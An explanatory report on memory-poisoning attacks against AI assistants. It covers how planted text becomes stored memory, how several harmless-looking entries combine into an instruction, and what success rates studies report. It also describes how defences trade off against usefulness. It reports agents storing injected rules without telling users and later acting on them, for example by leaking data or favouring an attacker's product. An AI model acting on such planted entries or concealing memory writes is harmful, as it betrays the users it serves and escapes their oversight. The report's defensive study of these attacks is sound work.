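# Memory-injection attacks that build up across sessions, and user confirmation of memory changes

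## How does an assistant's memory work, and who can write to it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot store information about their users and reuse it in later conversations. Memory poisoning means planting false or manipulative content in that stored information to influence what the assistant does later. An attacker may need only one stored item, or may spread the attack over several items that each look harmless. One possible safeguard is to have the user confirm each change to memory. How much that helps depends on whether users can recognise an attack from a single item, and whether they keep reading the requests after seeing many of them.

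In an invented case, a finance manager asks her assistant to compare three suppliers of payroll software. The assistant ranks one of them, Firm A, clearly first and gives sensible reasons. She has never expressed a view on Firm A. Over the previous two months, the assistant stored three notes about her while doing other jobs. It noted from a blog post that she relies on that blog for software advice, from a brochure that her company keeps payroll data inside the country, and from a shared document that she prefers a single recommendation to a list of options. Firm A owns the blog and contributed to the brochure and the document. It is also the only one of the three suppliers that advertises domestic storage. None of the notes names Firm A, and each would look unremarkable in a list of saved preferences.

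Microsoft (2026) describes a simpler scenario, also hypothetical, in which a finance chief signs a multi-year cloud contract because of one instruction that a "Summarize with AI" button had planted weeks earlier. The technique is in use. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 real businesses advertising themselves. The researchers counted attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

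### Forms of long-term memory

A session is a single conversation or task run. When it ends, the assistant keeps only what it has saved to long-term memory, which is information stored outside the model that the assistant can retrieve in later sessions. Each stored item is called a memory entry.

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts. ChatGPT's saved memories work this way, and a user can read the list and delete items. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now calls that list the legacy version. The newer version continually updates a broader summary, drawing on past chats and, depending on plan and region, on files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI dates the start of this shift to April 2025, when ChatGPT began to curate memories in the background from chat history, a process the company calls "dreaming". The older design makes it easier to have users approve changes,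 because adding an item to a list is a much more distinct event than gradually rewriting a summary.

A second form is a searchable store of records, where the assistant saves many entries and looks up a few for each request. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and fetches the entries closest to the request. The form of the records varies widely. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five such systems, including Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session; A-MEM, which keeps linked notes; and Graphiti, which builds a graph of entities and their relations.

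Other assistants store memory in plain-text files. Of these, security researchers have most closely studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, USER.md holds the user's preferences and MEMORY.md holds other lasting facts and decisions, and both load at the start of a session. Dated files hold daily notes, most of which enter the model's input only when a search retrieves them. The coding assistant Claude Code works similarly. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes instruction files that the user writes from notes that Claude writes itself.

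These forms overlap, as in OpenClaw, which uses both loaded and searched files. For an attacker, a more useful distinction is how an entry gets back to the model. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates unconditional from conditional incorporation. Incorporation is unconditional when the entry is in a file that always loads, so the model sees it whatever the user asks. It is conditional when the entry is in a searchable store and has to resemble the request closely enough for the search to pick it.

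### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose a user tells OpenClaw to remember that she prefers the programming language TypeScript. The model adds a line to USER.md, worded as a directive to prefer TypeScript. This is a memory write, the step that creates, changes or deletes an entry. The line stays on disk after the session closes. When she opens a new session the following week, OpenClaw loads USER.md into the model's input along with her request. This is retrieval, the step that selects stored entries and places them in the model's input. She asks for a small script to rename her photographs without mentioning a language, and the model writes it in TypeScript.

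An assistant can also save a memory without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user mentions liking Thai food, and ChatGPT may consider that when the user later asks what to have for lunch.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) organises the research on attacks by much the same sequence of write, store, retrieve and execute, adding phases for sharing and forgetting. It treats storage as an active step, in which a system may compress, merge or drop entries between sessions. A summary can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact.

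Yang and colleagues describe this cycle with two equations. Memory after session *t* is M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t)), where τ(t) is the record of the session and U is the system's method for updating its store. At the start of that session, the model receives c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t)) from memory, where x(t) is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. The important term is τ(t), because it contains the user's request and every web page, email and tool result that the assistant read during the session, all of which is input to the update.

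### How outside text becomes a stored entry

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the user did not write, such as a document, web page, email or tool result, and the assistant reads them while doing something else. (In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive through the user's own input.) Without long-term memory, the damage normally ends with the session. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, but if it stores the supposed preference, it might apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

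The entry is a separate copy, so it remains after the sender withdraws the email, the website goes offline or the user closes the session. According to OpenAI's help page on memory, a saved memory can even survive the deletion of the chat it came from. Xie and colleagues compare the attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which someone leaves malicious code on a website, for example in a comment field, and the site later serves it to other visitors. They divide the attack into injection, persistence, incorporation into a later session, and activation, when the assistant's behaviour changes. The attacker takes part only in the injection and does not need to know what the user will ask. The later stages happen through the assistant's normal operation.

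Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" buttons are links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, so the planted text sits in the user's input box and looks like something the user typed.

The model mistakes an injected memory entry for the user's own wish partly because it processes its input as one continuous sequence of text, with no structural boundary between instructions and material to work on. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that when several sources share that input, the model cannot reliably tell which passage came from where. Writing the entry to memory can then remove any remaining clues to its source. A claim in the middle of a web page is recognisably part of that page, whereas an entry that begins "the user prefers" mentions only the user. The assistant later retrieves the entry alongside preferences the user really did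 state, and memory is meant to let the assistant act on these without checking each time.

An assistant may also rely on a claim more because of how the system recorded it. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the assistants rely on the claim less. An assistant does not necessarily obey every entry it retrieves, and how often it does so varies widely between systems.

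### The write channels

In a systematic study from June 2026, Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which content reaches long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines the wording of the entry. Below, "system prompt" means the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and "compaction" means summarising a long conversation, either when it has nearly filled the model's input or when the session ends.

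| Channel | What sets off the write | What decides the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the assistant to save something | The text itself |
| System prompt policy | Anything the assistant reads during a task | The model's judgement of what is worth keeping |
| Compaction | A size limit or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary |
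| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks reusable | The model's judgement that the steps form a reusable skill |

An attacker needs text that resembles a command only for the explicit-instruction channel. If an assistant's policy is to save "relevant" information, it can save a false statement from an otherwise ordinary document because the statement looks relevant. Compaction is vulnerable to repetition, because the assistant tends to treat a claim as important if several passages make it in different words. An attacker can also make the text long enough to trigger compaction while the claim is still in context. In the fourth channel, saved procedures, an extra step that an attacker slips into a task can become part of the procedure. Some agents refine their procedures after each use and count a run that finishes without an error as evidence that every step belongs, including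 the planted one.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases covering six types of attack and seven kinds of task, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each case the agent does a routine task that exposes it to text planted by the attacker. A separate language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related request in a new session, to test whether its response reflects the instruction.

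The researchers ran MPBench on an early-2026 version of OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from the developer Nous Research. HERMES stored the planted instruction in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. The researchers call this the attack success rate, although it measures storage, not behaviour. Once stored, the instruction influenced the later session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. The difference was largest for plausible false facts that contained no command, of which HERMES stored 64.50% and OpenClaw 8.33%. Multiplying these storage rates by the share of stored facts that later had an effect gives an end-to-end rate of about 27% for HERMES and about 0.5% for OpenClaw.

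Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. HERMES has a broader policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. It also copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas the OpenClaw version in the test read memory only when the model called a search tool. The researchers conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are proportionally easier to poison. Two agents running the same model (GPT-OSS-120B) are weak evidence that the relationship is proportional. For email, Slack and web tasks, the benchmark also gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it through a tool. The direction of the result is easier to accept, since each of HERMES's design choices removes a point at which an attack could fail. Those choices also make memory more useful,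 so developers can't simply drop them.

OpenClaw has changed since the MPBench tests, so those figures describe an older design. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* now describes a provenance label on each indexed entry, which records whether the entry came from the owner, the agent, an untrusted outside source or the system. Program code assigns the label, so text on a web page cannot get the owner label by claiming to come from the owner. The agent can still store and search untrusted content, but the background process that updates MEMORY.md and USER.md leaves it out.

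The new one has gaps that its documentation acknowledges. For example, text from a web search taints the rest of that turn, but text from a local file does not, even if the file originally came from a stranger. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* also notes that a session can edit the memory files directly if its tools allow it, and that OpenClaw does not fully track edits made through shell commands.

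### One entry or several

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how the harm relates to what is visible when the memory is written. Its benchmark has 1,227 hand-validated cases in three groups.

In direct corruption, a single entry is openly false or harmful, such as a note that the company now distributes its software through what is actually the attacker's server. Any check on incoming entries has a fair chance of stopping it.

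Dormant corruption also uses a single entry, but the entry has no effect until a particular situation arises. Gao and colleagues give the example of a note saying that the month-end financial report should go to an additional address. On most days the assistant has no reason to act on the note, so watching its behaviour just after the write would reveal nothing. But a person who read the entry might well be suspicious, because it contains the whole instruction.

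In compositional poisoning, the attacker spreads the content over several entries stored at different times. Each entry is plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the assistant retrieves them together and draws a conclusion from them. In Gao and colleagues' example, one entry records that a company has two environments for deploying software, a second records that the newer one is faster, and a third gives the newer one's address. This example doesn't fully meet the definition, because the address is the attacker's and a well-informed reader could catch it. The payroll case has no entry that revealing. The categories can also overlap, because a group of entries may lie dormant until a request leads the assistant to retrieve them together.

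Compositional poisoning is the hardest of these patterns for a user to catch by approving entries one at a time, because the user could read every entry carefully and still never see the instruction that the entries form together.

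## How reliably does one planted entry affect later sessions?

An attacker has little reason to spread an attack over several entries if one is enough. Experiments with single entries are therefore the baseline for judging attacks that use several.

In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT gained a memory, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that outsiders could write to it. His post on the blog Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, describes three routes. ChatGPT opened a Google document through a connected account and saved each bullet point in it as a separate memory. An uploaded image could also plant memories. Attempts through web browsing failed at first, then worked only some of the time when Rehberger paired the memory request with a request for another tool or deferred it to a later turn. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than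 a security vulnerability. According to the timeline in his follow-up, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he showed in June that a planted memory could keep sending a user's data to an attacker across sessions. OpenAI fixed that exploit in September.

The strongest models now usually ignore a bare instruction to remember something, so researchers have automated the search for wording that works. Most of the figures below come from attacks developed this way.

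### Getting the entry stored

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory for the attacker to plant. The false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or persona in 500 pairs, and actions, such as where to send files, in the other 200. To find wording that would plant the memories, one language model proposed a text, a second explained why it had failed, and the first tried again. This produced a reusable template that could carry any false memory. The attacker could not see the user's memory and took no part in later conversations.

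When the model decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and 91.5% of the action rules, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the saved text kept the attacker's meaning. For comparison, an older, hand-made method that hides the false memory in an invented user review succeeded with false preferences 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5, never on Sonnet 4.6, and 79.0% of the time on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

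Storage was less reliable when a separate program, such as Mem0, selected what to keep from the conversation. For GPT-5.5, storage rates fell to 75.0% for preferences and 46.5% for actions.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted entry in 24 of 25 attempts. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

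Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, trained a model, MemGhost, to write the attack. Given a false memory, MemGhost produces one email meant to get a personal agent to store it. The researchers trained it against a simplified copy of such an agent, rewarding emails that got the memory stored without the agent mentioning it to the user. They then tested each email in a working inbox alongside ordinary mail. Five handwritten attacks never got anything stored on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 or on an agent built with the Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. When the agents checked the inbox in the background, MemGhost got its memory stored 96.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 73.2% of the time on the Claude Code SDK agent.

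### From a stored entry to a changed answer

Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories among harmless ones and started a new conversation, so that they could measure retrieval and later use separately from storage. The system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved for a related request, a false preference influenced the conversation in 42% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. In agent tasks, the system then took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases.

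The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 is only its storage rate for false preferences. Multiplying it by the retrieval and use rates (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) gives a success rate of about 50% for the whole attack. The researchers' own end-to-end success rates for related requests range across models from 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. For unrelated requests, the rates never exceed 5%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the action attacks well because it stored few of the planted rules. When a planted rule did reach its input during a related task, the model acted on it 60% of the time.

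Zhang and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the agent had to store the false memory, give no sign of it in its reply, and act on it in a later session. Over 56 test cases, MemGhost met all three conditions in 87.5% of background runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on the Claude Code SDK agent with Sonnet 4.6. The rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2% when the user had asked the agent to check the inbox and was waiting for the answer.

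The choice of cases favours the attack. The researchers drafted 200 false memories, inserted each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. They used 52 for training and the other 56 for testing. A randomly chosen false memory would presumably be less likely to change behaviour at the last stage.

In a further experiment, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. Full success on OpenClaw then fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, mainly because the agent's replies revealed the attack. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and in 48.2% the memory affected the later session. So this request helps only a user who reads the reply and then removes the entry.

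A changed answer may also look normal. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an imported note specifies which payee the agent should name in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. In a later session, with the note gone, it writes a complete and tidy summary that names the wrong payee. The researchers ran 288 cases of this general kind on OpenClaw and Claude Code, testing each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent had retained a rule from outside content, its later decision followed that rule in 59.4% to 76.4% of cases. On average, in 55.7% of cases the agent followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed nothing odd in how it worked.

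These percentages exclude cases in which the agent did not retain the rule. The user's request in the first session also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers allowed one follow-up if nothing reached memory. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how readily agents obey a rule they have already retained. Their smaller experiment comes closer to a complete attack. They put the instruction in a seller's image on a web page, showed it once to Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5, and counted all cases, including those in which the agent did not retain the rule. The agent retained the rule in 52.5% of cases and later chose the attacker's product in 40.0%, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

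### After many sessions

In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) studied a planted entry that arrives by email and stays inactive through ordinary conversations until the user brings up finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user said. The researchers built an email assistant with four interchangeable memory systems: an explicit list of saved facts, Mem0, a searchable store of conversation excerpts, and a plain history that drops its oldest text when full.

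After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. With GPT-5-mini the range was 15% to 85%, and the explicit list was the hardest to exploit. The attacker had unusual advantages, knowing the assistant's system prompt and memory design and tuning the email separately for each subject and each type of memory. The test set was small, with four cases for each of the five subjects. When the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless sessions, the attack on the plain history succeeded every time in 14 of 20 orderings and much less often in the other six.

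The results from Yang and colleagues look less alarming. They added one poisoned passage to a tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks, using GPT-5.6-Luna and the five memory systems described earlier. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking or travel, the attacker's objective appeared in 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks. After they tuned the passage to each memory system, the range was 9.3% to 46.3%. Four of the systems almost always stored at least part of the passage, so most of the variation arose after storage. In one run, Graphiti kept an exact copy of the passage, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, and none of these facts contained the passage.

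Prior history weakened the attack further. In longer runs that mixed fields, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The attacker's objective then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta, which had been among the easiest systems to exploit. The planted entry now competed with far more entries at retrieval. Even so, with Memora, the most vulnerable system, the planted entry affected at least one later task in 45.2% of runs.

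Differences in how the entries were tested help reconcile the two sets of results. Piet and colleagues tested the entry on the subject meant to trigger it, whereas Yang and colleagues counted all later tasks, including many that the entry had little chance to affect. An attacker who wants to influence one purchase or steal one tax return needs the entry to work only when that task comes up. The timing also differed, with the 100 harmless sessions coming after the entry was planted and the 48 conversations coming before.

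Yang and colleagues also found that a planted entry can multiply. When the agent acts on the entry, a record of that session is also saved to memory, and a later search may return both the original and the records that came from it. This happened in all five memory systems, and more often with the tuned passages. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. If so, an attacker may only have to plant one entry to end up with several that support each other.

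### What defences cost

Piet and colleagues tested four defences and measured how much each one reduced ordinary usefulness. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable store, after 100 harmless sessions. Task success is the average across seven kinds of task, such as recalling a stored fact or answering an email, when there is no attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success | Main loss |
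| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The assistant forgets most of its own earlier answers |
| Save nothing from a session that read email | 5% | 71% | Useful details from those sessions disappear |
| Limit stored pieces to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer facts end up in fragments |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | The assistant cannot read an email and then reply |

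Some complete failures are not visible in the averages. Under the last defence, every task that required reading the inbox and then sending something failed. That would make an email assistant close to useless for many people, though someone who uses an assistant only to ask questions would hardly notice.

The defences also protect against different things. Blocking outgoing messages guarantees that a planted entry can't make the assistant email data to the attacker, because ordinary program code enforces the rule regardless of the model's output. But the entry stays in memory and can still bias a recommendation, as in the payroll example. Saving only the user's own messages would have kept out all three payroll notes, but it would not stop Microsoft's "Summarize with AI" links, since their text arrives as if the user had typed it. Piet and colleagues could not apply this defence to the explicit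 list, because the assistant writes those entries itself and an injected instruction can influence what it writes.

Warnings in the system prompt used fewer resources but protected some models better than others. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to write instructions against saving memories from outside content. With these instructions, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false preferences, even when the attacker adapted the text to the defence. On the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, the instructions cut the storage rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

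### Why one study found agents hard to poison

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried to make Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex overwrite their own memory files with text from an untrusted source. They report that this rarely worked, but give no numbers for this initial exploration. In their main experiments, the malicious instruction was already in the file, as it might be if a user had copied someone else's configuration from a forum.

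The experiment used three planted instructions. One told the agent to add code to new Python files that would expose the user's private login key, another to install an old version of a software library with known security flaws, and the third to recommend a particular credit card. Each model had ten trials per instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%. But Opus 4.7 installed the flawed library in 90% of trials, and GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card in all of them. Models that recognise outright theft evidently still follow planted instructions that resemble a normal preference or project setting.

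Gadgil and colleagues also ran three-session sequences, with a harmless session between two test tasks. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first tests and 100% of second tests. The researchers say the rate rose because the agent became less suspicious when it found the malicious code already in a project file from its own earlier work. Haiku's rate for the flawed library fell from 80% to 10% because the library was already installed.

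Opus 4.7 never exposed the key in these sequences, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every one. It told the user that the credit-card rule looked like an injection and offered to delete it, but left it in place while it waited for an answer. The rule survived in nine of ten sequences, and a later session on a weaker model could still have followed it. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were less cautious about editing and sometimes deleted the credit-card rule themselves.

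When the two tests used different attacks, the order mattered. Opus 4.7 installed the flawed library in 70% of sequences when that attack came first, and in none when it came after the attempt to expose the key. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an obvious attack may make the model more cautious. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.7 also installed the library in 70% of sequences after refusing the credit-card rule. Rates based on ten trials can also vary widely by chance. For example, Haiku 4.5's rate for exposing the key in a first test was 80% in one set of trials and 60% in another.

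The table shows how differently the studies define success.

| Study | Where the test starts | What counts as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document the user shares | A related later request reflects the false memory | 41.0–73.9% for preferences, 3.0–66.0% for actions |
| Zhang and colleagues | An email in the inbox | Storage, silence and a later effect | 87.5% and 71.4% in background runs |
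| Piet and colleagues | An email in the inbox | The attacker receives private data after 100 sessions | 15–100%, without defences |
| Yang and colleagues | A tool result | The attacker's objective appears in a later task | 9.3–46.3% of tasks in one field, with tuned text |
| Wang and colleagues | A rule the agent has retained | A later decision follows the rule | 59.4–76.4% |
| Gadgil and colleagues | An instruction already in a file | The agent carries it out during a task | 0–100%, depending on model and instruction |

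Only the preliminary attempts by Gadgil and colleagues conflict with the other studies, and only about storage. The difference is most likely due to how much effort went into wording the attacks. Zhang and colleagues also got nothing stored on Sonnet 4.6 with handwritten attacks, and reached 73.2% only with a specially trained model.

Memory design probably contributes as well. ChatGPT's memory tool is meant to save small facts about the user, so adding one is routine. Claude Code and Codex treat their instruction files as standing orders, and Gadgil and colleagues suspect that the agents regard those files as more privileged. The agents did have permission to make changes, because the files in the test workspace told them to keep their own instructions up to date. Pulipaka and colleagues have more direct evidence that the surrounding software matters. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in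 a set-up modelled on OpenAI's product, but less when given the document format and memory tools of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant.

The task also matters, because an agent that has just been asked to adopt a convention, as in MemHarmBench, has more reason to write to memory than an agent fixing a bug. Sending MemGhost's emails to the workspace that Gadgil and colleagues built would help separate these explanations.

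### Attempts in real use

The best count from outside the laboratory is still Microsoft's, which found 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Every prompt openly asked the assistant to remember something or to treat a source as trusted in future. Many sites may have needed little skill to take part, because free software adds the buttons to a web page. Its promoters advertise it as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

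These counts cover only attempts, so they can't be used to work out how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier, because protections had changed. The handwritten attacks in the experiments are another reason for doubt, because the strongest models now tend to reject blunt requests to remember something, at least when the request comes from an email or a web page rather than the user's own input box.

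Gadgil and colleagues cite a more hostile campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious add-ons for AI agents altered the agents' memory files so that the attack would persist.

Neither Microsoft nor any of the experimental papers above reports a real attack that combined several harmless-looking entries. Microsoft's researchers would probably have missed one, because they looked for prompts inside links, and an attacker who spread claims across ordinary documents would not need a link.

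## How can several harmless-looking entries combine into an instruction?

An assistant can follow an instruction that appears nowhere in its memory if the model can infer it from entries it reads together. In a stricter version of the payroll example, the finance manager's assistant stores the three entries below in separate sessions over two months, from a newsletter, a brochure and a shared document. All the names are invented.

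| Stored entry | What it gives the model |
| --- | --- |
| The user wants payroll suppliers to meet her auditor's requirements. | A rule that will apply to the choice |
| Her company's auditor is Brook & Co. | Whose requirements count |
| Brook & Co. requires payroll suppliers to hold the Keystone certificate. | A test that a supplier can pass or fail |

She then asks which of three suppliers her company should use, and the model receives her request together with the suppliers' details and all three entries. It infers that the supplier must satisfy Brook & Co. and therefore must hold the Keystone certificate. Only Firm A holds one, because it runs the scheme. The model therefore rules out the other two suppliers and recommends Firm A, giving compliance as the reason.

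Every step follows from the entries, and an assistant that couldn't reason like this would be much less useful. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZoneClaw* that people's requests usually leave out details such as recipients, procedures and sources, and the agent fills them in from memory. The attacker may only have to lie in the third entry, since the first two could be true.

The argument fails if any entry is missing. Without the second, for example, nothing connects Brook & Co.'s rules to this company. The notes in the original payroll example depended on one another less. The note about domestic storage would have favoured Firm A by itself, so removing either of the others would have weakened the attack but not necessarily stopped it. The certificate example is therefore a purer case of what Gao and colleagues call compositional poisoning.

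### The conditions for success

An attack that needs every entry succeeds only if the assistant stores them all, retrieves them all for the same request and draws the intended conclusion. The probability of success is therefore

P(success) = P(all stored) × P(all retrieved, once stored) × P(intended action, once retrieved).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attack needs three entries, and that the assistant stores each with probability 0.9, retrieves all three together with probability 0.7 and acts on them with probability 0.8. The attack succeeds with probability 0.9³ × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A single-entry attack with the same retrieval and action probabilities would succeed with probability of about 0.50. In practice its chance would probably be higher, because one entry is easier to retrieve than three.

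Cubing the 0.9 assumes that the assistant stores or rejects each entry independently. It probably doesn't, since an assistant that saves one claim from a web page is more likely to save the next. The result would rise to 0.50 if the assistant always saved all three entries or none, and fall to 0.39 if it never rejected more than one. The assumption has little effect here, but it would have a large effect if the assistant saved a smaller share of entries.

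When an attack needs every entry to be stored, differences between assistants also grow. Dash and colleagues measured storage rates of 67% for HERMES and 34% for OpenClaw. At those rates, three independent entries would all be stored about 30% of the time in HERMES and 4% of the time in OpenClaw, so a twofold gap would become more than sevenfold. However, those rates come from attacks with a complete payload, and an assistant might save harmless-looking fragments more readily.

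An attacker can improve these odds by publishing each fragment in more than one place. In the illustration, two independent chances per entry raise the probability of storing each entry from 0.9 to 0.99, and the whole attack then succeeds about 54% of the time. This takes little effort if the fragments are ordinary-looking web pages or posts.

Entries in a file that always loads meet the second condition automatically, but the attacker will find it harder to meet in a searchable store. In the certificate example, a search for entries about payroll suppliers would probably return the first and third entries but could easily miss the second, which mentions only the auditor. The attacker could reword that entry to mention payroll, but this might make the three look more obviously related.

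An assistant that rewrites its memory in the background might also change the attack's chance of success. It could drop a fragment as unimportant, or merge all three into one line stating that payroll suppliers need a Keystone certificate. The merged line would be easier to retrieve, but a user could also read the whole instruction in one place.

As for the third condition, a model doesn't always act on what it finds in memory, and other entries may keep it from acting on a planted conclusion. Ma and colleagues planted a harmless convention in an agent's memory, which was to add a short review of risks and assumptions to finished documents, and then gave the agent 30 office tasks. The agent followed the convention in 14 tasks. That fell to four when its memory also contained a policy limiting unrequested additions, and to none when the user's own instruction overrode the convention.

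### Entries that repeat or support one another

Adding entries raises the chance of success when any one of them would be enough. If an attacker plants three copies of a complete instruction, each with a 0.9 chance of storage, the assistant stores at least one with probability 0.999. Retrieval is also easier, because the search only has to find one copy. But each copy contains the entire instruction, so anyone who reads one has seen the attack.

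Supporting entries fall between these extremes. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between a cautious tool, such as one that reads a server's logs, and a drastic one, such as one that shuts the server down. They planted three records that favoured the drastic tool without ordering the agent to use it: a technical fact, a description of a past incident and a recommended policy. They chose the records partly by how well each steered a test agent on its own, so this attack doesn't need all three.

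On one benchmark, agents chose the drastic tool in 78.6% of tasks, but in only 59.4% when the three records were all of one type, such as three incident reports. This was partly because the search found at least one planted record for 81.5% of tasks instead of 93.8%. But the ratio of successes to retrievals also fell, from about 84% to 73%, which suggests that different kinds of evidence were more persuasive than several items of one kind. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a statistic, an incident and a policy look like independent confirmation.

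These figures come from tests in which the researchers inserted the records directly into memory, after studying how the memory software rewrites text. When they delivered the records through conversation instead, success fell to 71.4% for the mixed set and 43.1% for the single-type set. The attack also weakened as the store grew from 300 harmless records to 2,000, at which point agents chose the drastic tool in 43.1% of tasks (coincidentally the same figure).

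Several planted records can also crowd out genuine ones, because a search returns only a limited number of entries. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), a few poisoned records made up a large share of the past experience that a data-analysis agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. Planted entries multiplied in tests by Yang and colleagues, which could give an attacker extra records without planting them.

Adding false evidence for a false rule, or repeating the rule, doesn't always make an agent more likely to follow it. Ma and colleagues sent OpenClaw an email with a false rule that outgoing mail should include a hidden copy to an address that belonged to the attacker. In a later session, the agent followed the rule in 12 of 15 trials. When the email also included false evidence that the company had reviewed and approved the change, the agent followed the rule in 11. OpenClaw had no step that asked for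 approval, so the rule didn't need this evidence to take effect. The researchers also repeated the rule, reworded, in ten sessions in a row. In all three runs, the agent had already adopted the rule after the first session, so repetition could not make adoption more likely.

### Do models put the pieces together?

Ma and colleagues also tried a split version of the hidden-copy attack. One email said that certain mail programs had to add an approved recipient, and another, apparently from the same IT department, gave the address. Neither email was enough by itself. The attack succeeded in all 15 trials on OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no added defence.

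With so few trials, the improvement over 12 out of 15 could easily be chance, but splitting the rule clearly didn't stop the attack from working. The set-up made the pieces easy to combine. Only two had to stay in memory, and OpenClaw loads its main memory files at the start of each session. The agent also read both emails during the same task, so it may have joined them while writing to memory. The result shows that OpenClaw can act on a split rule in a later session, but it is weaker evidence about fragments that arrive weeks apart.

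In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the joining step on its own, within a single task and without long-term memory. They split an unauthorised action, such as sending a confidential report to an outsider, into two fragments. They placed the fragments in emails, code repositories or Slack messages, along with a cue for the agent to find and combine them. An automatic search then rewrote the fragments and cue based on what the agent did, using up to 129 trial runs per attack.

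With about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler text around the fragments, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average across seven models. A complete instruction tuned by the same kind of search, but without the filler, succeeded in 32.8%. Fragments from an existing method that did no tuning succeeded in only 5.1%, so splitting an instruction doesn't help unless the attacker also finds effective wording.

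The filler mattered as much as the splitting. On the four models where the method had gained most, tuned fragments never worked without filler but succeeded in 75.3% of cases with it. Adding filler to complete instructions reduced success from 29.3% to 25.3%. One plausible explanation is that a model recognises the instruction when the pieces are close together, but misses it when it has to assemble them from a long text. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models refused harmful requests stated directly, but complied when they pieced the same requests together from fragments.

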